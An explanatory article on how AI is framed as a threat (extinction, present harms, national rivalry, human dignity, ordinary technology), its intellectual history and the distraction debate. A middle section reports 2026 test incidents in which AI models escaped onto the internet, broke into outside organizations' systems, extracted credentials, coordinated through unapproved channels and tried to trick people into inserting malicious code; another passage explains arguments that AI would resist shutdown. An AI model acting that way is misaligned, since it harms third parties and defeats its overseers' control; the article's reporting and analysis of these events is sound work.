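# Threat framings of AI and their effect on ethical and public debate

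## What is a threat framing, and which ones are applied to AI?

A threat framing of artificial intelligence (AI) emphasizes the technology's danger to something people value, such as human survival, a nation or human dignity. Scientists, company executives, campaigners, politicians and religious leaders all use threat framings, though not all the same one. The most far-reaching is the extinction framing, in which advanced AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. Other framings emphasize the damage AI already does, the risk of losing a technological race to a foreign power, or the erosion of what makes people human. Each involves different claims about who is at fault and what governments should do.

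How talk of a danger affects opinion, argument and law is a separate question from whether the danger is real. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that saying so leads governments into bad policy, or can consider the danger imaginary but the talk useful because it gets safety rules passed.

### How framing works

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives a widely cited definition. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames typically do this to define a problem, diagnose its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text need not perform all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters picked out certain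 civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and journalists argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because the idea got little publicity, it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. Entman also cautions that readers bring their own beliefs to a text, so finding a frame in it does not show that the frame influenced anybody. Writers on AI often forget this.

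Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, a speaker puts the same facts in different words. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none, which also comes to 200 lives on average. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under that option, and reworded the gamble to match, only 22 percent chose it.

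In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some facts or considerations over others. Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which most respondents supported the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. The two questions draw attention to different considerations, both of which may be worth caring about, and so are not paraphrases of each other.

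Most argument about AI frames the subject by emphasizing some aspects of it rather than by rewording the same information. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing both kinds of framing in one experiment, with 815 participants in the United States. Some read about AI in human terms ("how they think and make the decisions they do"), while others read the same material with mechanical phrases instead. The rewording made little or no difference to their views. A separate group read articles that stressed catastrophic dangers, and their views shifted substantially. Those articles also contained information that the other groups lacked, so the shift may not be due to emphasis alone.

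Calling a claim a frame does not rebut it, though "that's just a frame" is often used as a rebuttal in public argument. Entman's definition does not imply that a frame is false. 400 people do die under the program that saves 200, and some of the rebels in the Cold War stories were communists. Any description of a complicated event leaves things out, including the description a critic would put in its place. Showing that "AI could end humanity" is a frame identifies what the speaker stresses, but does not help settle whether AI could end humanity. Analyzing a frame can still bring out an omitted fact that would change the judgment, or show that the proposed remedy does not follow from the stated cause.

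### Five framings of AI

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The academics divided negative stories about AI into the "existentially spectacular", where machines surpass and overrun humanity, and the "individually threatening", where AI puts someone's livelihood or safety at risk. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews with an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. They describe "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists each promote the frame they favor, and identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main debates. The table sets out five framings by the functions Entman listed.

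| Framing | What is in danger | Who or what is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity's survival, or its control of its own future | AI systems more capable than people, and the developers racing to build them | A halt to the most advanced development, or an international ban |
| Present harms | People whom AI already injures, for instance through discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs or deepfakes | The companies and public bodies that build and use the systems | Liability, independent audits, enforcement of rights |
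| National rivalry | A country's security and standing | A rival state, and domestic rules that slow the home industry | Faster development, and wider use of AI in defense |
| Loss of human dignity | The special worth of each person | People who design, finance and use AI without regard for that worth | Shared responsibility, and technology built for the common good |
| Ordinary technology | Particular computer systems and the people who rely on them | Poor engineering, and the complexity of large systems | Security standards and bodies that respond to accidents |

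The extinction framing rests on the concept of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover control of their affairs. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, responds to this risk by calling for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. Campaigners sometimes combine framings. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed a call to prohibit such systems until scientists broadly agree that they can be built safely and the public strongly approves. The signatories listed economic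 upheaval and threats to civil liberties alongside extinction.

When AI is framed as a race with a rival country, the proposed remedy is often to move faster rather than to add restrictions. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 against restricting access to America's most advanced models, arguing that the country is in a global race and wins it by being "pro-innovation", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. This reasoning assumes that "if we slow down, China won't", as Alvin Wang Graylin, who rejects the premise, phrased it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. If the premise is false, the danger from a rival may remain, but the case for haste is much weaker. When officials accept such a danger as a threat to national survival, they may also claim exceptional powers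 to meet it, a process that political scientists call securitization.

Human dignity is the special worth that people ascribe to every human being, and authors variously ground it in God, reason, membership of the species or equal legal rank. Pope Leo XIV made it the center of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), in May 2026. He wrote that dignity "risks being overshadowed by new forms of dehumanisation", in the translation that LaPresse (2026) published; to dehumanize people is to regard or treat them as less than fully human. Leo XIV (2026) denies that technology is inherently evil, and holds that it takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. People disagree about which changes count as a loss. Transhumanists, who believe people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, including those on lifespan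 and intelligence, may welcome changes that others regard as an assault on human nature.

The ordinary-technology framing is a threat framing only in a weak sense. Its advocates accept that AI causes accidents, some of them serious, but deny that it differs in kind from other technologies. They mostly use the framing to respond to the other four.

### One set of events, five descriptions

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The basic facts come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had told the models to hack into computers as an exercise. OpenAI's models got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and Anthropic's through a connection that testers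 had mistakenly left open. Both companies' models then entered the systems of outside organizations. The main victim of OpenAI's models was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported three incidents involving its Claude models in July and a fourth in September.

The extinction framing starts from the absence of human direction. OpenAI itself wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Its agents left one another messages through unapproved channels, divided up the work and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats the events as warnings about capable models that are difficult to contain. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Miotti renewed the call for an international ban and compared the most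 advanced models to biological weapons. Klonick criticizes this framing but grants that researchers had warned of such a breach for years. The extinction argument also assumes that far more capable systems will escape their controls and that nobody will then be able to stop them. The incidents are more relevant to the first assumption than to the second. In its own cases, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

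The present-harm framing describes the same events in terms of victims and a responsible party. In the most serious of Anthropic's July cases, the model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, by Cody Combs (2026), quotes Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objecting that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, likewise said the story was about the company's lack of responsibility. This framing fits least well with the fact that no employee told the models to attack Hugging Face, which the extinction framing puts first.

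Writers concerned with national rivalry focus on what happened after the attack on Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted AI help in reconstructing the attack, but the leading American models refused their requests, so they turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned only that Hugging Face had used "their own open-source models". By contrast, Geoffrey Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026) presents the use of a Chinese model as the alarming part of the episode. Cory Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026) uses the episode to argue for getting capable models to defenders. In a Chinese version of the rivalry framing, Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026) casts the United States as the reckless front-runner, which should slow down while other countries catch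 up.

Leo XIV published his letter about two months before the disclosures, so the dignity framing of them has to be reconstructed from its principles. A writer applying those principles might point to related tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In those tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, models from both companies tried to trick real people into inserting malicious code into a software project. On this view, those people had become instruments for completing an exercise they knew nothing about. The writer would also share some of Gebru's complaint, because talk of rogue machines shifts responsibility away from the people who built and ran them.

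Advocates of the ordinary-technology framing emphasize mundane failures such as a misconfigured network, weak passwords, and logs that nobody watched in real time. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that security practices three decades old still decide the outcome. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that was meant to measure the size of the early internet but accidentally disabled about a tenth of its machines. That accident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The essay recommends building similar institutions for AI instead of prohibiting categories of experiment. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems will fail even under flawless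 management. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, so people who agree that a breach was a normal accident can still disagree about the remedy.

Much of the practical disagreement is about remedies. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that such a kill switch addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine, whereas in this incident a company had disabled its own safeguards and exposed a third party to harm. She would require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability. The two sets of measures are compatible, so a legislator unsure which diagnosis is right could vote for both.

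Some of these disputes can be tested against evidence, as Anthropic's change of description shows. In July the company called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the testing setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record, with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model's behavior barely changed until those signs became unambiguous. In September Anthropic withdrew the July description and called the conduct misaligned because it showed recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence, though the company still found no attempt at concealment.

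## Where did the idea that AI endangers humanity come from?

Stories in which artificial servants turn on their makers are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", a robot workforce destroys the people who built it. Today's extinction framing comes more specifically from a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Its speed would depend on whether each improvement was as easy as the last, and Good said little about that.

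Good's article contains a promise as well as a warning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Later, Good writes that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the sentence without the proviso. The omission is odd, because he had already published his own warning about badly programmed machines. Good became more pessimistic with age. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in his opening claim should have been "extinction".

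### Machine successors and the transhumanists

The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected machines to overtake people, and looked forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*). Moravec reasoned that people already hand down much of what they know through libraries and computers instead of genes. He argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could pass culture from one generation to the next without human bodies. He thought of the machines as humanity's children and their takeover as a kind of inheritance. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered the book dangerous. A decade later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) predicted that a thousand-dollar computer would have humanlike competence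 in forty years, but admitted that the household robots he had expected had not appeared.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the same forecast in darker terms. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this turning point the singularity.

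These ideas found an organized following in California, where Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its members hoped to use technology to escape aging, death and the limits of the brain, and mostly trusted markets over governments. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Moravec gave the keynote speech at the institute's first conference in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. The movement later set up more formal organizations, as Farman (2022) describes in *Transhumanism*. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to bring about the singularity quickly, but within a few years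 he concluded that it might destroy humanity, and his institute began working on how to prevent that.

People in these circles could believe both the promise and the warning because both follow from the forecast that machines will far surpass human intelligence and gain power accordingly. Anyone who expects this must expect machines to change nearly everything, but it remains uncertain whether the machines' goals will match people's. Someone who expects only modest progress has little reason for either hope or terror. The size of the hope also makes failure worse, because extinction would kill everyone now living and prevent the long, enhanced future that transhumanists expected.

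### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk", which people use to warn that AI endangers humanity. He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term for those that are both global and terminal. Such a disaster would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover.

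The wording comes from a transhumanist, and it shows. Read literally, it protects intelligent life from Earth and does not mention human beings. If machines replaced everyone and went on to flourish as Moravec hoped, it is not obvious that the definition would count this as a catastrophe, although Bostrom also describes existential risk as a danger to humankind as a whole. "Potential" is a loaded word too. Bostrom divides existential disasters into four kinds, with names that echo T. S. Eliot:

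- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through accident or malice.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that realizes very little of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses what people value.

By this standard, a society of contented humans who stayed as they are forever would have suffered an existential disaster. Farman objects that this values a posthuman form of life above humanness. That is a fair reading of the crunch, though Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. The objection has less force against the warning about AI, because a person can think it terrible for a machine to kill everyone without wanting posthumanity.

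Superintelligence first appears in Bostrom's list as a possible bang, because its builders might mistakenly give it the wrong goals. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person. A flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks. But AI was not yet the main worry in 2002. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that everyone is living in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Nanotechnology may have come first partly because of the audience. In Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom explains that the paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the institute, which promoted nanotechnology.

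Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He called this a subjective opinion, and it covered every cause on his list, not just AI. He also warned of a "good-story bias". People judge which futures are plausible partly from films, and a film in which heroes fight off robots is more fun than one in which humanity suddenly dies out. They may therefore overrate dramatic scenarios and underrate dull ones, so he suggested giving more credence to dangers that make poor stories. Machine rebellion has made a good story since Čapek, so the bias gives some reason to distrust intuitions about AI in particular.

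Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the main subject and supplied the argument that most later writers repeat. The argument has two central ideas. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be extremely capable and still pursue something people find worthless. The second is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A machine with a harmless-sounding task could therefore have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The argument also depends on the machine becoming powerful enough to win that conflict, and critics have disputed this step as much as the other two. The book reached people with money and influence, including Elon Musk, who recommended it in 2014 and described AI as potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following year he and Sam Altman,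 who had voiced similar fears, helped found OpenAI, with the stated aim of building advanced AI that would benefit everyone.

Some recent versions of the extinction framing don't involve a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two of them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems replace people as workers, makers of culture and officials until institutions no longer depend on humans and stop serving them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) expects smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption to accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts include damage that critics of the extinction framing usually count among present harms.

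Jedlička objects that the people in these scenarios hardly resist. Societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organize, which could change the course of events. He adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before any such system exists, much as a rumor of insolvency can ruin a healthy bank. If he is right, the framing will help shape the outcome whether or not its forecast is correct.

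### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former insider who worked for years on existential risk, give a much less flattering account of this history. In a 2024 paper, they ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform nearly any intellectual task, as an obvious goal. They answer that the race to build it is driven by a cluster of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. The table draws on Torres's explanations in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, and on the critic Ozy Brennan's definitions in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

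| Ideology | Central idea | People or groups associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to use technology to exceed human limits | Julian Huxley, World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | Humanity should expand into space and create, or become, many new kinds of mind | Max More, Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will come fairly soon, perhaps through an intelligence explosion | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
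| Cosmism (modern form) | Intelligence should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI |
| Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to improve the world as much as possible | Peter Singer, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Nick Bostrom |

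The claimed descent from eugenics is through transhumanism, in the first row. Eugenics began in the nineteenth century with Francis Galton, and its followers tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the United States, by Bostrom's count, officials forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave in the late twentieth century, when genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. Huxley, the biologist who named the movement in 1957, was a committed eugenicist. According to Torres, first-wave eugenicists went from trying to perfect humanity to thinking about transcending it, and their successors acquired the tools to pursue that goal.

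Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes what Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share besides ancestry. Many people belong to several of the groups at once, and followers believe in both a technological paradise and a possible apocalypse. Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes from the eugenics movement persist among them, and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Present and former billionaires have also put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL movement. Gebru says in the conversation with Torres that Anthropic alone received hundreds of millions from effective altruists.

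Gebru and Torres consider AGI inherently unsafe because nobody can design adequate tests for a system that supposedly does everything, as engineers can for one with a defined purpose. They argue that efforts to build AGI consume large amounts of energy and data, and that the damage falls most heavily on marginalized people. In their view, describing AI products as humanlike lets companies avoid responsibility for what the products do. Talk of existential risk also helps these companies, by letting them present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products and gather power. Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined systems for particular tasks instead.

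Parts of this case are much better supported than others. Gebru and Torres are more reliable than Bostrom on transhumanism's ties to eugenics. Farman, an anthropologist with no stake in the acronym, also links the movement to eugenics through Huxley and traces its spread into Silicon Valley. Bostrom's own history gives the movement a more respectable origin in the Enlightenment and compares it to the liberalism of John Stuart Mill. He condemns the eugenics programs at length, yet a page later he introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist who helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, without mentioning his eugenics.

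Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains a trace of the older tradition. Its list of possible "crunches" includes "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that people of high intellectual achievement might have too few children for an advanced civilization to survive. Bostrom largely dismisses the idea, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that natural evolution is too slow to matter before other technologies arrive. The passage supports the charge that eugenic concepts circulated among the field's founders, but the paper's argument about superintelligence does not depend on it. Quotations from prominent figures show that some leaders have held discriminatory attitudes. Showing that such attitudes are pervasive today, or more common than elsewhere in technology or philosophy, would require a comparison with other groups.

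### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off depends on how such machines work, not on Huxley's opinions about breeding. This objection is correct, but it addresses only part of Gebru and Torres's thesis. They mainly want to explain why companies pursue AGI, and history is the right kind of evidence for a question about motives. Their argument that nobody can adequately test an undefined system does not depend on that history.

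The idea's origins can also matter to a reader who takes the danger on trust. If a hundred experts warn of extinction, but most of them reached that view through the same few books, institutes and funders, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments. Their shared sources do not count against the arguments themselves, which a reader can examine directly.

Brennan concentrates on the disagreements within the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Gebru and Torres classify both as TESCREAList. Brennan concedes that the label has some use, since both men assume that the future will become very strange very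 soon and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and equal laws. But people can share such assumptions without sharing an ideology, and many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonize space.

Torres distinguishes "doomers" from "accelerationists" and says the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Their pictures of a good outcome are nearly the same, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, uses this similarity as part of its argument. The similarity is real but has little to do with what governments should do. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain and someone who thinks it is almost impossible will want opposite laws, even if both look forward to immortality.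 Brennan concludes that the disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, someone who does not will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because how much weight to give people who do not exist yet is a philosophical question, and the answer affects how much a society should sacrifice to reduce a small risk.

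Brennan observes that, despite the dispute, Torres is close to Yudkowsky on policy because Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Many of the best-known people who now warn of extinction did not come from these movements. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made their reputations in ordinary computer science long before they took up the subject. Hinton and Bengio received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The worry about machines with the wrong goals also has a source outside transhumanism. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, wrote that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.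 Russell often cites that passage.

Gebru did not accept Bengio as an outsider. When he published an essay on "rogue AI" in May 2023, she wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, and pointed out that he cited Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Bengio did draw on Bostrom's work, so he is not a wholly independent source of the argument. But if citing Bostrom makes someone a TESCREAList, nobody persuaded by his argument can count as evidence that it persuades outsiders. The more natural reading is that an eminent scientist examined a fringe movement's argument and found it better than he had expected. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, examined the same argument and rejected it.

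### From seminar to newspaper

Gebru recalls that when Musk first compared AI to summoning a demon, many people in the field laughed at him. The laughter had mostly stopped by 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. A week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them. The signatories asked whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and in the same passage they raised propaganda and the loss of jobs.

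The letter also cited a 2021 paper by Gebru and her colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They replied within days that the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing, and blamed its priorities on longtermism. No major laboratory paused training.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which led critics to suspect a commercial motive. The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures, because signatories did not have to agree on how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was, or what governments should do.

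Later documents call for stronger measures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose what modern AI will ultimately want, because they grow it through training rather than designing it piece by piece. They argue that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly want something other than human welfare and would take the resources people need to live. They call for an international halt. Their argument depends almost entirely on how reliably training can shape a system's goals. The evidence on that is mixed, and many researchers who take the danger seriously are less certain of the outcome than the book's title implies.

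A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published the call to prohibit superintelligence. The pause letter had proposed six months, whereas this ban would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. Its supporters were also far more varied. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Few of them have any connection with transhumanism, and some would presumably detest it. The TESCREAL thesis therefore cannot explain the range of people who now repeat the warning, though it may explain how the warning began.

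Public attention rose sharply again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Giving up a job over a warning is good evidence that the warning is sincere but weaker evidence that it is correct, particularly as colleagues with access to much of the same information chose to stay.

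### What text studies measure

Famous letters and resignations are a poor guide to how common the extinction framing is in ordinary talk about AI, so researchers have tried to measure this by analyzing large bodies of text. An early study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz covered thirty years of *New York Times* articles. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, fear of losing control of AI grew over that period, as did hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Hope and fear had also grown together among the transhumanists.

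Anthis and colleagues studied newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They used software to group the texts into topics by the meanings of their words, read the most typical texts in each topic, and then asked AI professionals what they thought of the results. They held 30 of their interviews in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and 27 in 2023, after it. Besides the debate over the pace of development, they identified two others. One is about whether experts design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from scale. The other is about where AI falls between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind".

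Advocates of the extinction framing take a side in all three. They typically say that abilities emerge unplanned, that the resulting system pursues its own goals, and that development should therefore slow down. Someone who regards AI as a tool that engineers fully specify will be baffled by the call to slow down. The researchers set out to build a theory from the material rather than test hypotheses, so their map is a better guide to what people argue about than to how many people hold each view.

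*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides firmer numbers from a narrower corpus, interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. A group of language models extracted each conclusion that a speaker reached about AI's effects, along with the premises behind it. The models labeled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Existential risk was among the most frequent subjects, but only 209 of the 1,943 conclusions, about 11 percent, concerned it. Jobs accounted for 120 and human relationships for 98.

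It was also the most polarized subject. Of the 209 conclusions, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and tested whether one person could consistently hold both.

| Subject | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
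| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% |

Optimists and pessimists about jobs are often talking about different things. One may expect new occupations to appear while the other expects hardship for truck drivers, and both can be right. But the two sides usually contradict each other about extinction.

Optimists and pessimists on the podcast differ mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. LeCun, for instance, argued that people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without an error. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they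 disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, and they suggest that pessimists on the show may have felt obliged to argue at greater length.

These results favor Brennan's view that the disagreement is mostly factual, but they do not refute Gebru and Torres. The host chose the guests, and many come from the milieu that the TESCREAL thesis describes. The models also had to infer the 42.5 percent of value judgments that speakers left unstated. More importantly, a method designed to find disagreement will miss what both sides take for granted, which would include the vision of the future that Torres says doomers and accelerationists share.

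## Does talk of extinction distract from harms happening now?

Many critics of the extinction framing argue that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, a claim that researchers call the distraction hypothesis. Confirming it would require showing that present harms get less attention than they would have otherwise. Heavy coverage of extinction is not enough to show this, and nobody can directly observe how much attention present harms would have received without it.

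The hypothesis combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- **Individual concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this.
- **Space in media and politics.** News stories, hearings and laws about extinction displace those about present harms. Counts of stories and laws over time bear on this.
- **Money and staff.** Funders and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on extinction instead. Grant records and career histories bear on this.

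One of these claims can be true while another is false. An editor might drop a story about a biased hiring program to run an interview about human extinction, even if readers stayed just as worried about bias. Shifting attention away from present harms is also not always a mistake. If AI had a high chance of killing everyone within ten years, it would be reasonable to move some people and money to that problem from others. Calling the subject a distraction usually implies that the danger is small or imaginary, which needs a separate argument.

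### What the critics argue

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published in June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in the editorial. One is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and exclude other people. Both complaints are about who sets the agenda, not whether ordinary readers can worry about several risks at once. In *Big bang, low bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies that such a large danger deserves discussion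 even if it is unlikely.

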